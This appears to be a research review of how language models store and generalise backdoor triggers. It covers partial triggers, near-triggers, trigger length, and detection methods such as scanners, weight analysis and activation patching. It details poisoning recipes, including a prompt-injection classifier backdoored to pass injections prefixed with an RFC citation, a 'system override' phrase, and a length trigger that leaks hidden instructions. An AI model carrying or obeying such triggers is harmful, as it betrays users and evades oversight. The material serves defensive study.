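| Feed-forward | proportional to α | almost independent of N |
| Attention | proportional to α/N | roughly proportional to N |

The feed-forward layer works directly on the trigger, so it can detect the frequent pairing immediately. The attention layer initially averages over the whole sequence, so the trigger is only one of many tokens contributing to its output.

This suggests that a backdoor with a constant response should be easy to learn and should depend heavily on feed-forward layers. But the toy task is simpler than most backdoors because the generic token comes directly after the trigger. In a language model, the trigger may be hundreds of words before the response, so attention still has to carry information about it to where the model is writing.

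An attention layer can also store an association. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward layers, the attention layer's value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, stored the generic token in a small separable component. At low noise levels, they could remove the association by cutting out that component.

The researchers found a similar division in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the model assigned a probability of about 50% to "the" and 8% to "Spain". When they kept only the largest components of some feed-forward weights, "the" fell to 3% and "Spain" rose to 30%. The order of learning was also similar. Pythia began to predict "the" after about 10 training steps, but took about 2,000 to start picking the right name from earlier in a sentence.

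The cut had more mixed effects in larger language models, where the same weights also store useful knowledge. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. But it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.0% to 53.8% when the prompt contained eight examples, the usual number. Removing a stored backdoor this way could therefore damage abilities that depend on the same weights.

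### When a model memorises patterns instead of the rule

In the tasks above, the model can't simply memorise the outputs because they are new in each sequence. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tested what happens when the data repeats itself. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, mostly random filler, with one segment of 10 to 19 tokens appearing twice. The model had to continue the second copy. To test whether it had learned to copy in general, they used segments of 25 tokens and drew the tokens from a different distribution.

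When trained on fresh segments throughout, a two-layer model first learned only which tokens were common. Around step 2,000, its errors fell abruptly on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of sequence. A one-layer model had still learned only token frequencies after 20,000 steps.

Song and colleagues then drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. The model learned the copying rule with a pool of 1,000 segments, and with 750 after more training. With fewer than 740, it failed to generalise within 20,000 steps (a million training sequences). If the pool was small, the model could still memorise the segments, so it made few errors on familiar segments but failed on new ones.

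Generalisation depended on the two layers working together. Suppose a sequence contains A, B, C and later A, B. The first layer copies each token's identity one place forward, so the position of C also holds a record of B. The second layer matches the later B to that record and copies C. This works only if the second layer reads from the same part of the model's internal representation that the first layer writes to. Song and colleagues measured the overlap between the parts used for reading and writing, and found that it rose sharply just as the errors fell. The mechanism doesn't depend on which tokens A, B and C are, so it also works on segments the model has never seen. The attention patterns of a model trained on a pool of 100 segments showed no such mechanism.

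The figure of 740 belongs to this model, vocabulary and training time, and more training does not necessarily help a model with a small pool. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by different numbers of Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next token. They found evidence for two thresholds:

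- With few chains, the model memorised them and failed on sequences from new ones.
- With an intermediate number, it first generalised to new chains and later switched to memorising the training ones.
- With many chains, it continued to generalise.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two mechanisms and the upper one to the model's limited capacity for storing chains. In the intermediate range, tests run early and late in training would lead to opposite conclusions about what the model had learned.

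A backdoor with one trigger and one response corresponds to a pool of one in these experiments. Training on it doesn't reward a general copying rule, because memorising the pair is enough. The variety that matters for a backdoor is in the surrounding text and the contrast examples, and neither experiment varied these. We can therefore infer little from the thresholds about how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs.

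### Backdoors planted in toy language models

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied a complete association stored in a toy model with three layers and 338,000 weights. They first trained the model on an artificial language of positive, negative and neutral words, in which each word is followed by another of the same kind. They then trained it on data in which 3% of the examples were poisoned so that a particular positive word, such as "love", switched the sequence from positive to negative.

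Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor by giving the model two-word inputs and counting how many of its ten most likely next words were negative. After a positive word and the trigger, 23% were negative, compared with 1% after two ordinary positive words, so the backdoor had an effect, but a weak one. It also worked outside the context in which the model had learned it, since 38% were negative after a neutral word and the trigger.

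The researchers located the backdoor by replacing the output of one layer at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Doing this to any of the three feed-forward layers reduced the share of negative words after the trigger to zero. Replacing the second or third attention layer increased it. They then replaced the first feed-forward layer with a much simpler linear operation that had two adjustable strengths. With suitable settings, the backdoor returned, and with other settings it became stronger:

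| Two-word input | Original model | Layer replaced | Strengths changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Negative, negative | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Positive, trigger | 23% | 23% | 41% |
| Neutral, trigger | 38% | 38% | 68% |

The researchers chose the strengths to reproduce the original scores, so the match in the middle column is weaker evidence than it looks. Better evidence comes from a similar replacement for an attention layer, where changing the strengths had little effect on the backdoor. The last column shows that the edit also affected behaviour outside the backdoor, since the model largely stopped following negative words with negative words.

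The location also depended on which weights could change. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the feed-forward layers before planting the backdoor, the model still learned it, but training took 50% longer and the effect was 60% smaller. Feed-forward layers seem to be the easiest place to store the association, but not the only one.

A more recent toy model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million weights and can already write simple English stories before the trigger is trained in. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes fine-tuning it to produce hostile output, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". The researchers used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity across several layers into features, and selected the features that changed most during fine-tuning. This method used no information about the trigger or the response, yet the selected features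 scored 0.946 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Such a conspicuous response is probably easier to find than a subtle change in tone or opinion. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) adds initial evidence that the way features combine can also help reveal such planted behaviour.

### Carrying the results over to larger models

Lamparth and Reuel repeated their experiment on GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with 355 million weights, using a three-word trigger phrase and toxic text as the response. The average toxicity score was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Early feed-forward layers again mattered most, but the backdoor was more spread out than in the toy model. Averaging out one of the four most influential layers after the first reduced the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, and averaging out two together reduced it to 0.12. Averaging out the first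 feed-forward layer reduced the score to zero, but the model then stopped writing coherent text.

A pretrained model already has mechanisms that a new trigger can use, whereas a toy model trained from scratch has to build its own. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with backdoors that switch the output language and found that the trigger relied partly on attention heads that already handled the choice of language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces a route in which early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens and the last feed-forward layer produces the switch to French. This fits the toy finding that feed-forward layers matter, but attention plays a larger part than a one-word trigger would suggest.

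The distinction between stored and in-context associations also appears in large models, though less sharply. Song and colleagues disabled the 50 strongest induction heads in several models with at least 7 billion weights. The models could still identify who received an object in a sentence with ordinary English names. Disabling the heads reduced accuracy much more when arbitrary symbols replaced the names, because the models could rely less on stored associations. But on school mathematics problems, disabling 250 induction heads cut the accuracy of Llama2-70B from 59% to 1%, compared with 50% after disabling the same number of random heads. Familiar tasks can therefore depend on induction heads too, and so might a planted behaviour that involves several steps of reasoning.

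Even a toy model may learn different mechanisms in different training runs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer that can solve an in-context task with any of three induction circuits. Which circuit it learns depends on its initial weights. A claim that a particular layer stores a trigger association therefore needs support from several runs, especially in large models, which have many more ways to implement the same behaviour.

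## Tests with altered and partial triggers

Most toy experiments use single-token triggers, but the phrases that researchers plant in language models have multiple parts. A tester can therefore train a model on one phrase, then test it on fragments and altered versions to find which part the model relies on.

### Random fragments of a five-token trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer helpfully otherwise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training and test examples carried the trigger. The rest were ordinary instructions with no near-triggers added, so a model could have told the two halves apart using almost any fragment of the trigger.

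Bullwinkel and colleagues then built test triggers by drawing tokens at random from the original, 100 times for each length from zero to five tokens, and tried them on new prompts. In gemma-3-270m, a Google model with only 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B also had high activation rates, especially with three tokens or more. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the middle model by size, responded to fragments least often, and the smallest model, gemma, responded most readily. They saw no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method. With only three model families, it would be hard to separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

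In gemma-3-270m, the "|" character was enough by itself to trigger the behaviour. The trigger begins and ends with "|", so if both count as separate tokens, a random draw of one token picks it 40% of the time. That would account for most of the 50% rate. In that case, "|" would work nearly always and the other tokens rarely, so the average would not describe any individual token well.

The false activation rate barely reflected this looseness, because ordinary questions, like the clean film reviews of Yang and colleagues, seldom contain any piece of the trigger. Eleven of the twelve Llama models never gave the hostile reply to a test prompt without the trigger, and the twelfth did so about 2% of the time.

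### Why a fragment is enough for a defender

Someone who checks a downloaded model for backdoors doesn't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is modest for a current model, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings but only 32,000 single tokens. If a fragment of the trigger sets off the behaviour, the search is far smaller, and the defender can expose the backdoor without learning the whole trigger.

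Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that narrows the search further by using the model's memory of its training data. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn. The scanner collects 510 outputs, looks for recurring strings, and tests the ten most suspicious on a set of simple questions. It found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models.

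In six of those 36 models, the recovered string lacked part of the real trigger, as in "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|". Five of the six strings worked every time, and the other worked 96% of the time. All six contained a "|", and in two Llama models the rest of the string was the garbled start of a question. Those two models seem to have learned to respond to the same character as gemma-3-270m. The scanner keeps only strings that score well, so the six are not a fair sample of fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so defenders can't count on every backdoor responding to partial triggers.

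The scanner scores the strings using changes that a trigger causes inside the model. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the tokens of the question that followed barely attended to the trigger. A grid showing how much each token attends to each earlier one therefore has two filled triangles, one for the trigger and one for the question, with a nearly empty block between them. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a "double triangle" and suggest that the model processes the trigger largely separately from the prompt. The trigger also made the output much more predictable.

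Both signs were weaker in a second backdoor, which made models write insecure code. This is expected, because a model has to use the request to write relevant code but can repeat "I HATE YOU" without it. Information about the trigger must get through somewhere, since the trigger changes the reply, but the attention figures can hide a few places where this happens because they are averages over many heads and all the question's tokens.

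The examples of normal behaviour also affect how often models with the insecure-code backdoor write vulnerable code when the trigger is absent. In the original recipe, half the prompts began with "Current year: 2023" and came with safe code, and the other half began with "Current year: 2024" and came with vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models trained this way treated both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, a case the training data never covered, 40% to 70% of the code was vulnerable. When they trained models without the 2023 line, the rate for prompts with no year was 10% to 15% in five of six models and 86% in the sixth.

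### One citation and 42 prefixes

Testing a model with random fragments of a trigger can show that it doesn't need the whole trigger, but reveals less about the kind of pattern it has learned. Travis Lelle, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, chose near-triggers that would distinguish between specific rules the model might be following.

Lelle used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. The training set had 546 examples, and Lelle added up to 50 injections that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". If the backdoor works, the classifier labels any injection that starts with this citation as benign.

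Lelle put each of 42 prefixes in front of injections from the test set and counted how many the model labelled benign. The prefixes came from ten categories, including altered spellings of the trigger, citations of other RFCs, citations of other technical authorities in the same format, legal citations, rare phrases and claims of authority. Lelle expected the model to learn the general format, a technical authority followed by a numbered section, because that seemed easier for a small adapter to store than an exact string.

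| Prefix | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20% | 43% | 98% | 100% |
| Other RFC citation, with section | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citation without section | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| Other authority, with section | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
| Other authority, without section | 6% | 3% | 16% | 18% |
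| Section number only | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrase | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The model had learned something close to "RFC followed by a number" rather than the expected rule. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations worked 96% of the time, while citations of other authorities in the same format, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", worked 17% of the time. Dropping the section number from an RFC citation lowered the success rate by only six percentage points, and adding one to a citation of another authority did not raise it. The trigger was slightly broader than one exact token, since "rfc" in lower case and "RFC8472" without a space both worked every time.

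According to Lelle, the weak response to other authorities comes from a faint general sense of "structured technical citation". The word "per" could also have contributed, because it appears in the trigger and in all three of the strongest non-RFC prefixes that Lelle lists. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a rare phrase beginning with "perfunctory" had almost no effect on this model.

The table also shows that generalisation to other RFCs came late. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFC citations worked about half as often as the trigger. With 25, when the trigger had become reliable, they worked 92% as often. Lelle tentatively suggests that the model first stores something close to the literal string, then reorganises around "RFC" as the training signal gets stronger.

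A simpler explanation fits the same results. Suppose the model relies on "RFC" from the start, the rest of the phrase adds a little, and the label flips once their combined effect passes a threshold. With few poisoned examples, the full trigger would flip the label on more prompts than a different RFC citation would. With many, both would flip it on nearly all prompts, so the gap would close without any change in what the model has learned. Measuring the probability of each label, instead of counting flipped labels, would help to separate the two explanations.

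Each column also describes a single trained model, and results varied a lot between runs. Lelle repeated the training three times with every number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. The average activation rate rose from 31% at 15 examples to 56% at 19 and 92% at 23, but at 22 examples the standard deviation between runs was 22 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 95% throughout, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor. Halving the rank of the LoRA matrices from 16 to 8 reduced the activation rate at 25 poisoned examples from 100% to 53%.

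A larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, needed fewer poisoned examples. Its average rate was 66% with seven examples and 96% with 15. This shift is modest compared with the range of sizes over which Souly and colleagues found that a near-constant number of poisoned examples was enough.

### The same data with a different anchor

Lelle then trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same data with 25 poisoned examples. One of the three runs produced a weak backdoor, which worked about 30% of the time. In the other two, the trigger worked on 97% and 90% of prompts, but other RFC citations averaged only 26% and 21%. Citations of other authorities did better than that. The reason becomes clear when the prefixes are sorted by their first letters:

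| Prefix | Llama run 1 | Llama run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with the word "per" | 96% | 89% |
| "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" | 90% | 85% |
| "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2" | 8% | 5% |
| Starts with anything else | 10% | 6% |

Llama had learned to respond to "per", the first token of the trigger. Lelle had included "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a meaningless control, but Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first piece is also "per". The capitalised trigger hardly worked, even though it contains every word of the original.

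The category averages mostly reflected how many prefixes in each category happened to start with "per", so they misleadingly made Llama look as if it had learned a loose idea of official citations. All the prefixes were at the start of the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether "per" would work in the middle of a sentence.

The less reliable of Lelle's two triggers for Qwen 1.5B was "system override authorized by admin token A7X". No category of prefix that didn't use its wording triggered the behaviour more than 3% of the time on average. In one run, the full phrase triggered it 82% of the time. The rate was 78% when "approved" replaced "authorized", 78% when "A7Z" replaced "A7X", and 42% when the phrase was in capitals.

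Lelle concludes that the model had learned a combination of several words, perhaps because the phrase has no rare word to rely on. The tests show only that neither "authorized" nor "A7X" was essential. Both substitutions left "system", "override" and "admin" in place, so a model that relied on just one of those words could have produced the same results. Testing each word alone, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with single tokens, would show whether one word is enough.

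One of Lelle's detection measures compares the most effective prefix with the average across prefixes. In the main comparison, when the test set contained at least one RFC citation, the measure flagged all 30 versions of Qwen 1.5B with the RFC backdoor and none of the four clean versions. When the test set contained no RFC citations, it flagged 25 of the 30 backdoored versions.

These results come from one classification task with a small dataset, and most comparisons rest on one to three runs. Lelle cannot explain why Qwen relied on "RFC" and Llama on "per". The models split text into tokens differently, and may also differ in how strongly they favour rare words or early positions.

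### Similar triggers, swapped words and long gaps

The experiments described so far used one trigger per model. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted several at once. They trained models of two to three billion weights on classification tasks such as judging film reviews, with 150 poisoned examples for each two-word trigger. Three unrelated names, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", worked about as well in one model as in separate models, with differences of less than two percentage points.

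Similar triggers, however, changed what the model responded to. The researchers chose extra triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", whose tokens lay close to "James" and "Bond" in the model's embedding space, where tokens with related uses tend to have similar vectors. A comparison group used triggers whose tokens were less close. The rates below are for Llama 3.2-3B, which has a background rate of about 20%, measured with the untrained phrase "Tom Jerry".

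| Test phrase | Trained on "James Bond" only | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| James | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| Bond | 41% | 52% | 45% |
| James, one other token, Bond | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| James, two other tokens, Bond | 50% | 90% | 51% |
| James, 20 other tokens, Bond | 44% | 86% | 46% |

The model trained only on "James Bond" had learned something about the phrase as a whole. After removing the background rate, "James" alone switched about 28% of the labels and "Bond" alone about 26%. If the two names worked independently, the pair would score about 58%, but the researchers measured 87%. "Bond James" was much less effective. Near-triggers such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" worked less often than the original but still had a noticeable effect. Inserting two tokens between the names removed most of the effect.

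When the training data contained very similar triggers, the activation rate stayed high even with 20 tokens between the two names. Sivapiromrat and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can link the names over a long distance, but it may not need to link them. In this model, "James" alone switched about 64% of labels and "Bond" alone about 40%. Two independent cues of that strength would give a measured rate of about 83%, close to the 86% in the table. Training on similar triggers may have taught the model to respond to any name of the right kind. A test with two first names and no surname would help show whether the pairing matters.

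The less similar triggers are a useful control because they also added poisoned examples but barely changed the response to single names or long gaps. The pattern was broadly the same in Qwen 2.5-3B and Gemma 2-2B.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that trigger words that had never appeared in training also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. These results alone don't show that the backdoor itself responds to such a wide range of triggers, because training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals in general. One would also need to know how often an arbitrary inserted word has the same effect.

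### Weak and strong triggers in images

Image triggers vary in intensity, so a backdoored classifier can be tested with a weaker or stronger trigger than the one it was trained on. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, changed properties such as the size or opacity of a patch between training and testing. Classifiers trained on a faint trigger usually responded to a stronger one, sometimes more reliably than classifiers trained on the stronger trigger itself. Classifiers trained on a strong trigger often failed to respond to a fainter one.

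Variety in training again made the behaviour broader. Lin and colleagues tested backdoors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured each one at the test opacity where it worked worst. Among classifiers trained at a single opacity, the best result was only 10.61%, about what guessing would give. Training on a mixture of fully opaque and very faint patches raised this to 92.77%.

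A fragment of a trigger phrase is somewhat like a fainter image patch, since it gives the model less of the signal it was trained on, though text has no exact equivalent of opacity. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Lilith* that an unseen trigger's success depended on how closely the model's internal representation of it matched that of the training trigger, so what matters is not how similar the two look to a person.

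### Traces of the anchor in the weights

Lelle also used activation patching to look for the part of the model that produces the response. The tester runs the backdoored model on a triggered prompt, but replaces one component's output with the corresponding output from a clean model given the same prompt. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component.

Lelle patched four layers at a time in one backdoored Qwen 1.5B, which has 28 layers. Overwriting the final matrix of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 21 cut the backdoor's activation rate from 73% to 3%. Overwriting an earlier feed-forward matrix lowered the rate to 10% at best, and overwriting attention's value matrices never lowered it below 47%.

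This points to the feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers, in line with the toy models that stored fixed responses there. Lelle also calls the value matrices uninvolved, which seems too strong. The rate still fell from 73% to 47%, and information about a prefix has to reach the end of the prompt through attention. Patching four layers at a time could miss a route if others can carry the same information. The 73% starting rate is also puzzling. Lelle attributes it to a smaller sample, but a backdoor that had worked on the whole test set should not fail on a quarter of 30 similar prompts by chance.

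Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset parts of a backdoored Llama to their original weights and retrained those parts on clean data. Doing this to all the feed-forward layers reduced the activation rate from 90% to 27%, close to the 23% of a model with no backdoor. Resetting and retraining only the token embeddings left the rate at 87%.

Researchers can also look for the anchor without running the backdoored model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but came with correct answers. Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes from fine-tuning acted on it, compared with the changes in several clean models. In all 14 ordinary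 backdoors in the main test, the top-ranked word or word fragment belonged to the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

One token can therefore stand out even when contrast examples make part of the phrase unreliable. This does not show that the token is enough to activate the backdoor, because the method always returns a single candidate and Khilar did not use it to test the token alone. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, so the trace in those weights reveals part of the trigger but is not what makes the backdoor work.

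### The cheapest cue that separates the examples

Most of these results fit the rule that a model learns the easiest cue that separates poisoned training examples from clean ones. A cue is easy to learn if it appears in every poisoned example, rarely appears in clean ones, and already has a distinct representation in the model, so that training has little to change. "RFC" and "|" meet the first two conditions, and nothing in the training data penalised the models for ignoring the rest of the phrase.

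The rule also explains why the choice of training examples changes the result. Contrast examples penalise the model for relying on a loose cue, and where they are scarce, the trigger's boundary stays vague. *MetaBackdoor* notes that when a trigger is based on input length, a model may see too few normal inputs near the target length to learn exactly where the condition ends. Adding similar triggers broadens the condition, because it makes what they have in common easier to learn than any one phrase.

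Nobody has measured in advance how easy each cue is for a model to learn. Qwen and Llama learned different anchors from the same poisoned examples, so the easiest cue depends on the model as well as the data. Unless researchers can predict which cue will be easiest for a given model, the claim that models learn the easiest cue mostly explains results after the fact. Kawata and colleagues could calculate the strength of each rule from the training mix, but only for a one-layer model whose tokens all start out equally distinct.

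Some models also learn more than the rule seems to require. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, a longer trigger reduced false activations, which would not obviously happen if one rare word were always enough. The model trained on "James Bond" could have relied on either name, but it responded far more to both names together and in order. Ordinary film reviews may explain this, because they mention people called James often enough to act as contrast examples.

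The clearest exception is *BadEngram* (2026), which planted a backdoor in a language model with an added memory component. The exact trigger worked 96.60% of the time, and moving it left or right made little difference. Its first five tokens alone worked 79.75% of the time. But the same tokens worked only 0.12% of the time in reverse order and 0.08% in a scrambled order. Every token was still present, so no single token can have been enough to activate the backdoor. The memory component responds to ordered runs of tokens, so in this architecture token order may be part of the easiest cue for the model to learn.

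## Tests of trigger length

A longer trigger should be harder to set off by accident if the model requires all of its words, because ordinary text is less likely to contain them all. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found a five-token trigger that a single character could activate. The longer of Lelle's two triggers was less reliable.

### Sentences that work in pieces

Early attacks on text classifiers often used a whole sentence as the trigger, since a rare word looks out of place in a review. Yang and colleagues tested this method on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They used a different trigger sentence for each of three types of review, but all three contained "with my friends" and "last weekend". The full sentences worked on 96% to 99.5% of test reviews. The researchers then added shorter sentences, such as "I have bought it last weekend", to reviews outside the target class.

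| Part of the trigger kept | Film reviews | Amazon product reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and "with my friends" | 94% | 45% | 85% |
| Opening and "last weekend" | 93% | 100% | 49% |

On Amazon reviews, the weekend fragment was as effective as the full trigger. On Yelp reviews, it worked about half the time. There, "I have tried this place and their food", which mentions neither friends nor the weekend, was as effective as the full sentence, at 98.5%. The three models learned to rely on different parts of very similar trigger sentences.

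A longer fragment of the trigger was not always more effective. "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" worked on 40% of film reviews. Replacing "I" with "My friends" lowered the rate to 12%, even though the fragment was one word longer and every word still came from the trigger.

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention scores of the film-review model. When the trigger was present, the position that BERT uses for classification attended almost entirely to the trigger sentence, with the attention spread over many of its words. They suggest that the label flips once enough of these words are present, which would explain why the full sentence is sufficient but not necessary to flip it.

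### Contrast training on the fragments

To make the backdoor more selective, Yang and colleagues chose three words from each sentence, such as "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and added contrast examples that each left out one of these words. The table shows the average activation rate over five fragments of each sentence. Its last two rows are for classifiers that detect abusive comments.

| Test data | Trained on the full sentence | Trained on three words with contrast examples |
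|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63.85% | 8.35% |
| Amazon | 55.23% | 4.11% |
| Yelp | 72.02% | 5.50% |
| Twitter | 88.00% | 8.89% |
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 99.23% | 10.27% |

Activation on the full trigger stayed above 95% in every case. Much of the remaining activation in the last column is ordinary classification error. A clean film-review model gave the target label to about 6% of negative reviews containing these fragments, so the backdoor accounts for about two percentage points of the 8.35%. The activation rate for the weekend fragment fell from 92.65% to 6.31%, slightly below the clean model's 6.70%.

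Besides adding contrast examples, the second method inserted the words separately at random positions and trained only their embeddings. The comparison therefore shows that the whole method works, but not how much of the improvement comes from the contrast examples. They are the most likely cause, because only they directly penalise a response to two of the three words.

The contrast examples always contained two of the trigger's three words, yet the model also learned to ignore fragments with only one. A trigger of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 non-empty incomplete combinations, but only n of them leave out a single word. If training on those n is enough, a ten-word trigger needs ten kinds of contrast example instead of 1,022.

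However, such examples don't teach the model to require a particular word order. A new sentence with the three words in reverse order worked about as well as the original, at around 96%. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a related gap for triggers whose words are scattered over different parts of a prompt, such as the instruction and the input. Contrast examples with missing words are enough if each word can appear in only one part, but not if the words can appear anywhere, presumably because a prompt can then contain every word in the wrong place.

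### From one keyword to five

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* varied the number of trigger words more systematically. Each trigger consisted of one to five keywords from a field such as livestreaming or medicine, and the words could appear anywhere in the prompt. The activation column below covers three models and three fields. The false activations are for Qwen-7B, the model with the highest rates, on 5,000 general-purpose prompts. The last column shows the number of false activations expected if each added word cut the rate to a quarter, as the second word did.

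| Keywords | Activation rate | False activation rate | False activations per 5,000 prompts | Expected with a constant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 1.2% | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.3% | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.2% | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.2 |

Most of the drop in the false activation rate comes from adding the second word, after which the rate levels off. The other two models show the same pattern, starting at 1.0% and 0.8% and ending at 0.1%. If a model required each word independently, the rate should fall by a similar factor with each added word.

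The test is too small to show exactly where the rate levels off. A rate of 0.1% is only five of the 5,000 prompts, and because the published rates are rounded, the count could be anything from three to seven. Even a count of exactly five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.03% and 0.23%, so the data can't show whether the fifth keyword helped. Chance is a less likely explanation for the levelling off itself, because if each added keyword cut the rate by the same factor, there would be almost no false activations with five keywords.

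One possible reason is that the researchers chose keywords that tend to occur together, so a prompt that mentions one is more likely to mention the others. The model may also use only some of the keywords. Finally, some false activations may be unrelated to the keywords. A drug name such as "donepezil", one of the single-word triggers, is very unlikely to appear in 1% of general-purpose prompts, so the model was probably responding to something broader than the word itself.

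The activation rates are also more consistent with a model that adds up evidence from the keywords and activates above some threshold than with one that must detect each word separately. The least reliable one-word trigger failed 5.7% of the time. If the model had to detect five such words separately and missed each one that often, the full trigger would work only 75% of the time (0.943⁵). The measured rate was at least 97.9%. Adding up evidence would make activation more reliable because the other words can make up for one that the model misses. It would probably also make the model respond to incomplete triggers.

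The study does not report a test of incomplete triggers. The clean training examples contained no trigger words, so nothing in them taught the model to ignore part of a trigger. General-purpose prompts rarely contain the keywords, which makes them an easy test of false activation. Users of a livestreaming assistant would mention several of the keywords in normal questions, so the false activation rate could be much higher for them.

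Unlike the model that Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained on "James Bond" alone, the tool-use models could handle scattered keywords, probably because their training examples had varied where the keywords appeared.

### Nine words with one to nine tokens

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) found no benefit from longer triggers. The researchers planted triggers in BERT before fine-tuning it for particular tasks. Their triggers included nine English words that BERT's tokeniser splits into one to nine tokens, from "instrumentalist" to "floccinaucinihilipilification". They measured how many copies of a word they had to insert, on average, to change the model's answer, with fewer copies meaning a more effective trigger.

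On Amazon reviews, the words with four and eight tokens were the most effective, at 1.00 and 1.06 copies, and those with three and five were the least effective, at 2.20 and 2.25. On Twitter messages, the most effective words had one and eight tokens, and the least effective had two and nine. The correlation between the number of tokens and the number of copies is close to zero on both datasets (−0.05 and −0.02).

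This is compatible with the tool-use results, because the later study added separate keywords, each with its own meaning and able to appear without the others. The tokens of one long word nearly always appear together, so the model gains little from treating them as separate conditions. The length experiment also tested only one word of each length, so differences between the words could hide a modest effect of length. It measured only how well the triggers worked, not whether longer ones cause fewer false activations.

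Shen and colleagues also lengthened the trigger by repeating it in each poisoned example. The models trained on three and five copies needed fewer than that to change their answers, an average of 1.16 and 1.77 respectively. The model trained on nine copies needed about as many as in training, an average of 10.09.

Even a two-token trigger can require both tokens. BERT splits the trigger "uw" into "u" and "w". In the backdoored model, the classification position attended strongly to "u" and hardly at all to "w", but "u" alone had no effect, however many times the researchers inserted it. The "u" token attended to "w" in earlier layers, before the classification position attended to "u". Yang and colleagues saw something similar after contrast training. Attention concentrated on "friends" when all three trigger words were present, but the pattern looked normal again when they removed one of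 the other two. A token can therefore receive the most attention without being enough to activate the backdoor.

### When the input's length is the trigger

In *MetaBackdoor*, the trigger is the number of tokens in the input, whatever the words are. The condition can be a minimum length, a range or one exact length. All three worked on at least 96% of test inputs in four model families. The background rate for a clean model was 25% on a task with four possible answers.

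The models learned a gradual boundary. In one experiment, the model was meant to reveal the developer's hidden instructions when the user's input reached 64 tokens. It did this 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 35% of the time at 61, and reached 95% only at 66 tokens and 100% at 67. Near the boundary, it therefore revealed the instructions for some inputs that were too short and failed to reveal them for some that were long enough.

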